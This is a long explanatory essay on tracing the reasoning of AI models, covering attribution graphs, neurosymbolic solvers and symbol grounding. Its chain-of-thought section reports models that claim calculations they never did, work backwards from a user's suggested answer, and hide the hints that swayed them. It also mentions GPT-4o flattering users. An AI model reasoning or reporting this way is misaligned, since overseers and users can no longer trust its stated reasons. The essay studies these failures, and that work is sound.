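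Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph to the nodes and connections with the most influence. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. They then group similar features by hand. For the Dallas prompt, the main part of the result looks like this:

```
"Dallas"  ──► "Texas" ─────────┐
                               ├──► "say Austin" ──► Austin
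"capital" ──► "say a capital" ─┘
```

The diagram describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself by suppressing groups of features and watching what changed. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. The researchers then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento", which it would not have done if it had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin.

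The diagram has no premises, although it looks a lot like a derivation. It contains a connection that makes "Austin" more likely when "Texas" and "say a capital" are active, but no statement that Austin is the capital of Texas, which a reader could check and cross out. The full graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used the shortcut and the two-step route together. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes of some sort in almost every prompt they studied.

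A medical example is closer to the decisions people want explained. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests, and asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances. Its active features included several for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the prompt did not contain the word. Pregnancy and blood pressure contributed most to activating these features. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a sign of the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders it had also represented.

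Other cases were less clear. For a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain, partly because of features for a blocked coronary artery and similar emergencies. Those features received only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had compared the possible diagnoses at all. They warn against using such tools as a reason to trust a model's medical advice without an expert.

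### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. An inference engine, by contrast, records a derivation for every conclusion it reaches.

Attention causes many of the failures. The method copies the attention patterns without explaining them, so it can leave out the step that matters. For example, the model answers B when asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traces this answer to a feature that marks option B as correct, but does not show how the model determined that 1945 was the right year. Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) addressed this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation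 Through Feature Interactions* by explaining attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and adding them to the graphs.

Tracing also stops at error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no inputs of their own. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malicious software in scrambled spelling, it refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't see where the refusal came from.

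A graph also shows only active features, but an answer can depend on a feature that is inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to weaken the "can't answer" features, although the model lacked the information to answer. Researchers can find such a mechanism only if they already suspect it and add the inactive features to the graph. s(CASP) has an advantage here because it can justify a negative answer.

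The substitute model can give the same output as the original on a prompt and still work differently inside. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues used the graph to calculate how strongly one feature influences another, then switched the first feature off in the original model and measured the effect. The rankings from the two methods had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also disturbed both models in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects still pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (again, 1 is perfect), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Long chains in a graph are therefore less reliable than short ones, and their links need testing in the original model.

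*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an attribution graph mainly explains the substitute, which researchers usually judge by whether its outputs match the original model's. Two systems can produce the same outputs in different ways, as the rules and the network that reacted to the word "school" did for Ann. The paper accepts that experiments on the original model can justify an explanation in principle, but objects that they do not scale. This objection seems right for a hospital that wants every recommendation explained. It is less of a problem for a developer investigating one alarming answer, since Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can usually see the overall picture in a graph within an hour or two, though testing it takes longer.

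The method has spread well beyond Anthropic. Neuronpedia, a website for this kind of research, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, a Google model that accepts images as well as text, but still relied on human experts to work out the final diagram. *DifFRACT* (2026) extended it to the image generator FLUX.1. The generator still produced recognisably the same pictures when all 32 of the MLPs under study were replaced, without any error nodes.

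The substitutes are improving slowly. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) tested a new way of choosing which features may be active. On 100 prompts, it raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617. This score is the share of influence on the answer that researchers can trace back to the words of the prompt, and the rest starts at error nodes. A more lenient measure, which gives credit for partial explanations, rose from 0.894 to 0.902.

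Researchers could avoid much of this work if different networks used the same mechanisms. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar internal circuits. If it is false, researchers would have to investigate each new model from the beginning. A rule such as R1, by comparison, has the same meaning in any engine that can read it.

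Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who works on these methods, assessed their practical value in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He saw no reason in principle why people could not understand machines they built, since biologists study systems nobody designed. But he could not name a clear case of these methods succeeding in AI safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of activations played a part. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on behavioural testing in the near term, while investing in interpretability for later.

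### Reading the chain of thought

Reading a chain of thought takes far less work than building an attribution graph, and anyone can do it. The chain may also do more than explain the answer afterwards. The model uses the text it has written so far as input for the next piece, so an intermediate result can affect the final answer, though it is hard to know whether it did.

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare three cases. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a longer problem. The graph showed that it used the square root of 64, as it had written. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

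In the third and most troubling case, the model again needed the cosine of 23,423, but this time the user said that he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Because the next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, the model divided 4 by 5 internally and wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as though it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to reach the new one. Suggesting wrong answers to the square-root problem had no such effect.

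Each line of that reasoning looks like an ordinary forward step, but the model had worked backwards from the conclusion. MYCIN also reasoned backwards, but it got its facts from the physician or its rules and could not invent one to reach the goal.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' chains of thought leave out such influences. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once plain and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned relying on the hint. It did so in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Chains that left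 out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

In Ann's case, such a hint could be a note that the consultant is happy with tetracycline. A model might change its advice because of the note and then write three paragraphs about dosage and infection without mentioning the consultant. A nurse could check every sentence and still not learn why the advice changed.

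These figures probably overstate the problem for harder tasks. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may be unable to do a long calculation without recording intermediate results. Both models also date from early 2025, though newer models are not necessarily more transparent. In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability, meaning that a model's written reasoning had become a less useful guide to what it was doing.

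The two ways of tracing a network can support each other. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) proposes building small attribution graphs for individual sentences of a chain of thought and looking for mismatches between the graphs and the text. This method would miss mismatches involving computation that the graphs leave out, so finding none would be weak evidence that the text is faithful.

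### Can a trained network reason logically?

Tracing a network's reasoning would matter less if networks could not reason properly. In *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*, Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026) argue that systems trained on data will fall short of symbolic logic however much data they get.

Dong and colleagues use the syllogism as their test case. A syllogism is an argument about three groups, with two premises and a conclusion. For example, if no young child should have tetracycline, and all patients under eight are young children, then no patient under eight should have tetracycline. Of the 256 forms of syllogism, 24 are valid. To pass their test, a system must recognise every valid form and construct a counterexample to every invalid one, even when the inputs differ from its training data.

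They tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and a smaller version, GPT-5-nano, on all 256 forms. They wrote each form with ordinary words, with joined pairs of words such as "City_Socrates", with single letters, and with long random strings. An answer got full credit only if its explanation was also right.

| Terms in the syllogism | GPT-5: correct decisions (of 256) | GPT-5: explanation also correct | GPT-5-nano: correct decisions (of 256) | GPT-5-nano: explanation also correct |
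|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 255 | 239 | 250 | 160 |
| Joined words | 255 | 234 | 252 | 230 |
| Single letters | 251 | 236 | 250 | 226 |
| Random strings | 256 | 231 | 247 | 222 |

GPT-5 made no wrong decisions with random strings, but 25 of its correct decisions came with a wrong explanation. These 25 cases are the most important result in the table for anyone who wants to trace a conclusion, and an accuracy score alone would not show them.

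Scores have risen with newer models, though, so the limit does not look fixed. In earlier tests by the same group, the best score for correct decisions with correct explanations was 46.9% for GPT-3.5 and 82.4% for GPT-4o. GPT-5's best is 93.4%, and OpenAI has released stronger models since.

Dong and colleagues therefore need to show that the remaining gap cannot close, and they offer several arguments. One is based on how a language model chooses its next word, which is by dividing a total probability of 100% among all the candidates. If all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C and, if there are any A, some A are C. The model cannot give "all" and "some" a probability of 100% each. This is true, but it doesn't make the model wrong, because it reaches a correct conclusion with either word. When asked separately whether each conclusion follows, it can answer yes to both with near certainty.

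They also argue that training stops once accuracy reaches 100%, so wrong explanations behind right answers never get corrected. This is true only if developers reward nothing but the final answer. Developers can also reward correct steps, and a proof checker can do this automatically when the steps are in a formal language.

Dong and colleagues also argue that a network trained to go straight from pictures to conclusions has two conflicting tasks. To recognise objects, it should fill in missing parts, such as those of a cup behind a book, but to reason, it must add nothing to its premises. They demonstrate the conflict with Euler Net, a small network that receives syllogisms as pictures of coloured circles. It scored 99.8% on pictures like those in its training, but 56% on randomly drawn ones. After 19 rounds of extra training on its own mistakes, it reached 97.8%. Given pictures with half-circles,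 it sometimes completed them and sometimes ignored them, and between any two such cases there was always an intermediate arc that it might misread.

This shows that Euler Net can misread its premises. A logic engine avoids the mistake only because someone has already converted the picture into symbols. If a recognition program supplied the premises, the engine would reason from that program's errors, as with Ann's dictated age.

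Language models have a similar weakness, since an argument's subject can affect how they judge its logic. They are more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that people are too. They argue that neural networks now show abilities that researchers once thought only symbolic systems could have, such as combining familiar ideas in new ways. About 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. Griffiths and colleagues also acknowledge that changes in spelling or capital letters can still alter a model's behaviour unexpectedly, which would never happen in a system that processed only logical form.

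The impossibility claim is therefore not proven, and Dong and colleagues report that a specially designed neural network can decide syllogisms perfectly without training data. Their complaint is about learning from examples, and it is a serious objection to treating a test score as a guarantee. An inference engine's soundness covers every possible input, whereas GPT-5 scored perfectly with random strings but got five forms wrong with single letters.

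Syllogisms are also very short. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) found that performance on planning problems depends on two separate abilities. One, which it calls operational reasoning, improved strongly with model size and with written reasoning. The other, exploring a large number of possible combinations, hardly improved with size and became slightly worse when models wrote out their steps. If logic problems follow the same pattern, larger models will keep getting better at individual inferences but will still struggle to search through thousands of possibilities, which a symbolic program can do without skipping any.

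## The case for joining a neural network to a logic engine

Supporters of neurosymbolic systems want to use a language model to read text that an inference engine cannot, such as a doctor's note. They want to use the inference engine for long searches through rules, which it does better than the language model.

*The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) gives three reasons why logic alone is not enough. Nobody can write down everything a program needs to know about a field, few statements are true without exception, and cameras and microphones produce far more data than handwritten rules can deal with. There are 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible black-and-white pictures of 16 by 16 pixels, so nobody could write a rule for each.

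They also object to relying on networks alone. Networks need a lot of data, are hard to build expert knowledge into, and do worse when circumstances differ from their training. They can also give a high probability to an answer that breaks a known rule. A network trained on past prescriptions might learn that young children rarely get tetracycline, but nothing would stop it from recommending the drug for a young child.

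Belle and Marcus conclude that reliable AI probably needs both a neural network and a logic engine, though having both won't guarantee reliability. They add that perhaps nothing else can work. This second claim is harder to accept because it assumes that larger networks won't overcome these weaknesses, and GPT-5 did far better on syllogisms than its predecessors.

d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, is more concerned with errors that build up over many steps. To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a program must first find the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then his mother. A network's calculations are approximate, and small errors can grow from one step to the next. A rule such as "if A then B" applies exactly, however long the chain.

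He proposes to extract rules from a network while it is still learning, let experts correct them, and train the network further on the corrected rules. His method is to "learn a little, reason a little, repeat". For example, a network that compares towers of blocks might yield the rule that if A > B and B > C, then A > C. The same rule holds for handwritten digits and for numbers the network has never seen.

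The rules can still contain errors. Extracted rules match the network only approximately, and a long chain of slightly wrong rules is unreliable, as it was with Cyc's default rules. d'Avila Garcez concedes that extracting knowledge from something as large as a language model may be impossible.

In a looser sense, the developers of the largest models already join the two kinds of system by having their models call calculators, search programs and proof checkers. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, describe these tools as central to the current generation of models. Belle and Marcus give the example of asking ChatGPT for the distance from Chicago to Tokyo. It might get the answer wrong by itself, but an extension could turn the question into a query to Wolfram Alpha, a program that looks up facts and calculates with them.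 The calculation is exact, but the language model still selects the tool and determines how the result is used. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, warn that models are often unreliable at both.

Some people doubt that joining a neural network to a logic engine makes AI safer. The person who started the online discussion *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?* mentioned HOUDINI, which builds programs out of small trained networks. A reader can see how HOUDINI combines the networks, but not how each one works. One commenter replied that nobody knows of a neurosymbolic design that is meaningfully safer than an ordinary network. Whether that is right depends on how much the network determines before the logic engine runs.

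### From text to formulas and back

In the most common design, a language model translates text into formulas, an inference engine, or solver, derives the answer, and a program puts the derivation back into words. Two systems from 2023, Logic-LM and LINC, helped establish this design, according to *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose a hospital's guideline reads "Do not give tetracycline to children under eight", and a doctor's note reads "Ann, aged 6, sore throat. Started tetracycline this morning." The system works in four steps:

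1. Before it sees any patients, the language model translates the guideline into R1 and R2. A pharmacist reads these two rules and corrects them if necessary.
2. The language model reads the note and writes two facts, `age(ann, 6)` and `prescribed(ann, tetracycline)`.
3. The solver applies R1 and R2 to these facts and derives `withhold(tetracycline, ann)`.
4. A set of templates turns the derivation into English: "Withhold tetracycline from Ann, because she has a prescription for it and is a young child. She is a young child because she is 6, and 6 is less than 8."

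Once the language model has written the facts, the solver derives the conclusion without further influence from the model. In a chain of thought, the model writes the conclusion as well. *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (Chen, 2025) shows a chain of thought in which the two premises imply "no" but the model gives the opposite answer, an error that a sound solver can't make.

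The language model could still write `withhold(tetracycline, ann)` as a fact. The solver would then derive the answer at once, and the derivation would be valid but worthless. CPUNeSy, the system that Li and colleagues built, prevents this with a list of the predicates that the language model may use for facts. (A predicate is the name in front of the brackets, such as `age`.) The list leaves out every predicate that appears in the head of a rule. In Ann's case, the model could write facts about ages and prescriptions, though it could still get her age wrong. Only the solver could conclude that she is a young child or that the hospital should withhold the drug.

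Companies can already buy tools of this kind. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) cites the Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails service. These checks compare a language model's answers with rules formalised from a company's policy documents.

### Where formalisation goes wrong

Some formulas contain syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, and the solver can't parse them. It stops with an error message instead of giving a wrong answer.

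Developers can prevent most grammar errors in the formulas a language model writes. As the model picks each piece of text, a separate program can rule out pieces that would break the grammar of the formal language. Chen tested this on StrategyQA, a collection of yes-or-no questions such as whether Leonardo da Vinci trained Jackson Pollock. One small language model wrote premises in English, another translated them into formulas, and a solver derived the answer. The grammar filter reduced the share of questions that got no answer from 17.8% to 1.5%.

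But accuracy rose only from 48.5% to 54.5%, and guessing would get about half the answers right. The model that wrote the premises scored 60.6% with an ordinary chain of thought. Chen's models were small and are now old, so we can't judge current systems by these scores. But they show that a system can produce formulas that nearly always parse and still be wrong very often.

Many of those formulas parsed but did not mean what the English meant. In Chen's experiment, one premise might give a date as "1519" and another as "16th century", and the solver could not compare the two. In *Large Language Models and Foundational Ontologies*, Garbacz gave six short English texts to a model trained to translate English into logic, and none of the translations came close to the right meaning. One of the most obvious errors was confusing "every" with "some".

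Cyc's developers ran into the same problem with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They asked it to translate into Cyc's formal language a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain day. The result looked nearly right at first, but several predicates had the wrong names or the wrong number of arguments, nothing stood for the "you" in the question, and the date was represented as touching the object. The developers still hoped that Cyc could repair such drafts by comparing them with the original English.

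Some translation errors are harder to spot than a date that touches things. For example, the language model might translate "under eight" as A ≤ 8. The rule parses, and it gives the right advice for Ann, who is six, and for Bob, who is twelve. It is wrong only for patients who are exactly eight, so a pharmacist might not notice the error unless one of the test cases had that age.

A translation can also be correct but incomplete, because people leave out what they expect their readers to know. Suppose the guideline covers all tetracycline antibiotics, and Ann's note says "doxycycline". A doctor knows that doxycycline is a tetracycline, but the solver derives nothing unless someone supplies that premise.

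Missing premises may explain part of Chen's result too. He attributes the gap between 54.5% and 60.6% to the translation into formulas, arguing that the system gathers facts the same way a chain of thought does and that the solver makes no mistakes. But the solver needs every premise written out, while a model writing a chain of thought can skip one and still answer correctly.

The language model could add the missing premises, since it can supply a great deal of information about antibiotics, but some of what it adds may be false, and the system could then reason from a falsehood. Limiting the system to what is in the note would avoid that risk but leave out the premise about doxycycline. A reviewed list of drug families would solve this particular problem, though people would have to write more of the system's knowledge by hand.

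Many systems send the solver's error messages back to the language model and ask it to try again. Bembenek (2025), in *Current Practices for Building LLM-Powered Reasoning Tools Are Ad Hoc*, points out that nothing forces the model's next attempt to take the error into account, so the loop may never end. The loop also depends on the solver reporting an error, and it reports none for A ≤ 8.

### Right, wrong or undecided

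A formalise-then-solve system can answer correctly, answer wrongly or give no answer, so a single accuracy figure is not enough to judge it. For a hospital, the most dangerous outcome is a wrong answer with a valid derivation.

To reduce wrong answers, CPUNeSy has the language model read each text twice and gives an answer only if both readings lead to the same result. For some tasks, the model also checks the facts behind the answer against the source. Li and colleagues tested the system with two language models, Seed and DeepSeek. The tasks were to decide whether a contract supports a given statement (ContractNLI) and to do medical calculations based on patient notes (MedCalc-Bench Verified).

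| Test and language model | Chain of thought: correct | CPUNeSy: correct | CPUNeSy: wrong | CPUNeSy: no answer | CPUNeSy with fallback: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts, Seed | 79.6% | 81.4% | 11.6% | 7.0% | 84.9% |
| Contracts, DeepSeek | 79.9% | 70.9% | 9.0% | 20.1% | 83.3% |
| Medical calculations, Seed | 66.1% | 72.5% | 5.5% | 22.0% | 90.1% |
| Medical calculations, DeepSeek | 71.5% | 63.5% | 3.1% | 33.4% | 90.4% |

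With DeepSeek, CPUNeSy gave fewer correct answers than a plain chain of thought on both tests. But when it answered a medical question, it was right 95.2% of the time. The "fallback" column shows the results when the same language model answered the undecided questions without certification. Far more answers were correct, but up to 9.6% of DeepSeek's medical answers were wrong, compared with 3.1% without the fallback. A hospital would also have to show which answers came from the fallback, since those have no checked derivation.

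Li and colleagues also ran the older systems on these tests. Logic-LM did better than a chain of thought on the medical calculations, scoring 75.5% with Seed and 77.5% with DeepSeek. On the contracts it scored zero with both models, while LINC scored 16.0% and 0.2%. A score of exactly zero suggests that the translation failed on every contract, so it is weak evidence about the reasoning. All these scores also come from one research group's runs of its competitors' systems.

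The solver's contribution is clearer on a set of 240 legal questions. Each question requires a chain of two to four rules, and some are missing a link in the middle. In Ann's case, for example, a note might give her brother's age but not hers. Chain-of-thought reasoning got 84.6% of the questions right, and a solver with no further checks got 98.8%. CPUNeSy scored 97.1%, which is not a statistically significant difference from the solver alone, but it answered 233 questions correctly and left the other seven undecided. Li and colleagues examined twelve failures of the methods without CPUNeSy's checks, and in each one the system had skipped exactly one link.

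So the solver accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. The extra checks mainly remove wrong answers without replacing them, and they also discard some correct ones. Among DeepSeek's answers about contracts, 252 were wrong even though both readings agreed. Checking the facts against the contract removed 63 of these, along with 51 correct answers. With Seed, it removed only 8 of 128 wrong answers, along with 14 correct ones.

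The choice of language model also matters. When Li and colleagues used DeepSeek or Qwen2.5-72B to read the legal questions, CPUNeSy scored 7.9 percentage points below the best method that used the same model without a solver. These models tended to make the same mistake in both readings. Rereading a text catches occasional mistakes, but if a model always takes "sixteen months" to mean sixteen years, rereading will not reveal the error.

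### A lower bound on coverage

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how often such a system will produce a complete, certified derivation. They assume that a language model proposes the inference steps and that a checker verifies each one. The derivation is complete only if the model proposes every step, every valid step passes the check, and the model formalises every premise. If a derivation has n steps and m premises, then:

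```
P(complete certified derivation) ≥ (1 − μ)ⁿ × (1 − η)ⁿ × (1 − ε)ᵐ
```

Here μ is the highest chance that the model fails to propose a step, η is the highest chance that the checker rejects a valid step, and ε is the highest chance that the model fails to formalise a premise.

A derivation might have 10 steps and 5 premises, with error rates of 2% for proposing a step, 2% for checking it and 5% for formalising a premise. The model then has at least a 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, chance of proposing every step, and the chance that every step passes the check is the same. The chance that it formalises all five premises is at least 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Multiplying the three gives about 52%, so the system might answer only about half of such questions, even though each part works at least 95% of the time.

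For Ann's derivation, which has two steps and four premises, the same error rates give 75%. With 20 steps and five premises, the guarantee falls to 34%. Better translation that cut the error rate for premises from 5% to 1% would raise the original 52% to 63%.

The multiplication assumes that failures are independent, but they often cluster because one badly written note can cause several. Other notes then have fewer failures, so the system may produce complete derivations more often than the formula suggests.

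The proof also leaves out errors the system makes every time it processes a certain kind of text. Suppose the language model always fails on notes in an old format, and 10% of notes are in that format. The 52% then applies only to the other 90%, which lowers the overall guarantee to about 46%.

A hospital can use the bound to work out how many answers to expect, but the bound doesn't limit how many of them will be false, because a certified derivation can still rest on a false premise.

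### Probabilities instead of facts

In the formalise-then-solve design, the language model writes `age(ann, 6)` whether the note was clear or barely legible. DeepProbLog, a system from 2018, keeps the network's uncertainty. It builds on ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts have probabilities, and takes those probabilities from a neural network. The predicates that the network supplies are called neural predicates.

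Its standard example is to add two handwritten digits. A network looks at each picture and gives a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. To keep the numbers small, suppose it considers only two digits possible for each picture:

```
0.9 :: digit(picture1, 3)        0.8 :: digit(picture2, 5)
0.1 :: digit(picture1, 8)        0.2 :: digit(picture2, 0)

sum(X, Y, Z) ← digit(X, A) ∧ digit(Y, B) ∧ Z = A + B
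```

The program works out the probability of each combination by multiplying:

| First digit | Second digit | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| 8 | 5 | 13 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |

Two combinations give a sum of 8, so its probability is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The trace contains both derivations and shows that nearly all of that probability comes from reading the digits as 3 and 5.

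The rule for addition can also help to train the network. Suppose the training examples are labelled with the sum, 8, but not with the digits. Only two combinations remain, and 3 and 5 account for 0.72 of the remaining 0.74, or about 97%. Training can therefore push the network's probability for a 3 in the first picture from 90% towards 97%. The network can thus learn to recognise digits without any labelled digits, though it can also learn symbols with the wrong meaning. Marra and colleagues add that the logic program only has to supply the probabilities and need not be differentiable, that is, built from functions whose slopes training can follow.

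A network that transcribes the doctor's dictation might give Ann's age as 6 with probability 0.7, 7 with probability 0.1 and 16 with probability 0.2. She is under eight in the first two cases, so the probability that she is a young child is 0.8. If the network gives a probability of 0.95 that the drug is tetracycline, the probability that the hospital should withhold it is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. A nurse who sees that figure next to the derivation knows to ask how old Ann is.

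The figure is only as reliable as the network's probabilities. Marra and colleagues warn that an output between 0 and 1 may not behave like a probability. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.95 also assumes that errors about the age and the drug are independent, which is doubtful if both come from the same noisy recording. Developers can model this dependence, but doing so makes the calculation harder.

Calculating the exact probability of a conclusion can be hard. Two pictures of single digits have 100 possible combinations, but two ten-digit numbers have 10²⁰. There are shortcuts for addition, but Marra and colleagues note that no fast method is known for the general problem. Some programs calculate upper and lower limits for the probability and narrow the gap until the answer is precise enough. If a hospital wants a warning whenever the probability is above 0.5, the program can stop as soon as the lower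 limit passes that value.

Developers have begun to combine this approach with language models. *PL-Guard* (2026) describes a system in which a language model translates a written policy into ProbLog rules in advance. The system then uses these rules to check another model's answers, which is meant to ensure that the policy is followed without refusing harmless requests.

Logic can also play a part only in training. *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* proposes that people question a network in logical formulas and train it further on those they want it to satisfy. One such formula requires the same outcome G for any two people with the same level of risk:

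```
∀x, y:  Risk(x) = Risk(y)  →  (G(x) ↔ G(y))
```

Belle and Marcus caution that a network may not obey such a rule after training. This approach also gives up much of the benefit for anyone who wants to trace an answer, because the network produces the answer by itself, without a derivation to print.

### What the trace leaves out

Marra and colleagues point out that the derivation does not explain how the network produced its symbols. How much this matters depends on whether anything else checks them. No proof checker can verify that Ann is six, but one can verify the mathematical proofs written by AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system. Chiatti and colleagues note that AlphaProof cannot explain why it proposes a particular lemma, or intermediate result. However, the lemma needs its own proof, which the checker verifies, so a bad suggestion only wastes time.

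A person can often check a premise against its source. CPUNeSy's design keeps a record of the source that supports each premise, so a trace could show `age(ann, 6)` next to the words "Ann, aged 6". A nurse can compare the two in a few seconds without knowing anything about the network. This works well for notes and contracts, but less well for a faint shadow on an X-ray, where the network may respond to something a doctor cannot see.

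Comparing premises with their sources also doesn't reveal what the network has left out. Suppose the guideline allows tetracycline for a young child if a consultant has approved it, and the approval appears in the last line of the note. If the language model misses that line, every premise in the derivation is true and matches the note, but the advice is wrong. To find the mistake, the nurse would have to read the whole note, which the system was supposed to make unnecessary.

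Bembenek suggests a design in which a symbolic program carries out every step and the language model only recommends which rule to try next. A bad recommendation can slow the program down, but it cannot make the program reach a conclusion that its rules don't support. He has published only a sketch and a small trial, in which ChatGPT produced correct derivations for one logic program. The design would make it safer to search a large set of rules, but it needs premises that are already in formal language, so a person or another system still has to translate the doctor's note.

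## Whether symbols mean what their names say

A nurse who compares `age(ann, 6)` with a doctor's note assumes that `age` stands for age. The inference engine does not depend on that assumption. The connection between a symbol and what it is supposed to stand for is called grounding, and critics inside and outside symbolic AI have long complained that a well-chosen name can hide a lack of grounding.

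### The renaming test

An inference engine uses a name only to check whether it matches another name. We can therefore replace every name in the four tetracycline statements with a random string, as long as we make the same replacement everywhere:

```
F1   qxv(k71, 6).
F2   wop(k71, m04).
R1   zth(P) ← qxv(P, A) ∧ A < 8.
R2   jub(m04, P) ← zth(P) ∧ wop(P, m04).
```

The engine derives the same tree as before:

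```
jub(m04, k71)               by R2, with P = k71
├── zth(k71)                by R1, with P = k71, A = 6
│   ├── qxv(k71, 6)         F1
│   └── 6 < 8               arithmetic
└── wop(k71, m04)           F2
```

Every step is still valid, and the soundness proof still holds because it never depended on what the statements were about. But a physician could no longer confirm or reject either fact. Only "6 < 8" is still readable, because the engine has arithmetic built in.

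The renamed statements could equally describe a delivery business. Suppose k71 is a parcel that weighs 6 kilograms, `zth` means "light", m04 is a courier with a booking for the parcel, and `jub` means "should collect". The same derivation that led to withholding a drug from a child now leads to the conclusion that the courier should collect the parcel.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, used this test to challenge the belief that logical and causal models are easy to interpret and neural networks are not. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (Wentworth, 2022) takes a textbook diagram in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. With only the labels changed, the same diagram and mathematics could describe how the season affects his bedroom temperature and his exercise,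 how these affect his sleep, and how his sleep affects the next day's work. He calls the labels "suggestively-named LISP tokens" (LISP is a programming language that was popular in symbolic AI).

For Wentworth, interpreting a model means connecting its internal parts to things in the world, for example by finding a neuron in a neural network that responds reliably to trees. The equivalent task for a logical model is to remove the labels and work out which variable represents trees, and he argues that we are no better at this than at interpreting neural networks. A variable called "tree" may track trees badly, or not at all. He suggests we are lucky that neural networks are winning, because their unlabelled nodes make our ignorance obvious.

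In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott, himself a symbolic AI researcher, mocked programmers who named a program's main loop UNDERSTAND and then believed that it understood something. He advised them to call it G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that it did.

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, gave the problem its usual name in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese, as a first language, from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more unknown characters, and adding entries would not help. Harnad proposed connecting the most basic symbols to the world through perception, and suggested neural networks as a way to learn the connection. Neurosymbolic systems that take their premises from a network use much the same approach.

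### How much the missing names matter

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, agreed with Wentworth's main point but thought the title went too far. A probabilistic model that solves a problem with 5 unlabelled numbers is obviously easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000. But if the model needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion, people can interpret neither. The tetracycline statements contain only six names, four for predicates and two for Ann and the drug, so a hospital could define them all on one page.

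This reply applies only to small models. Byrnes himself expects that a probabilistic model with general intelligence would have billions of unlabelled nodes learned from data. Another commenter doubted that M would usually be much smaller than N. He argued that it can be when people understand a process well enough to constrain the model, as in physics, or when the data are too noisy to support a complicated model.

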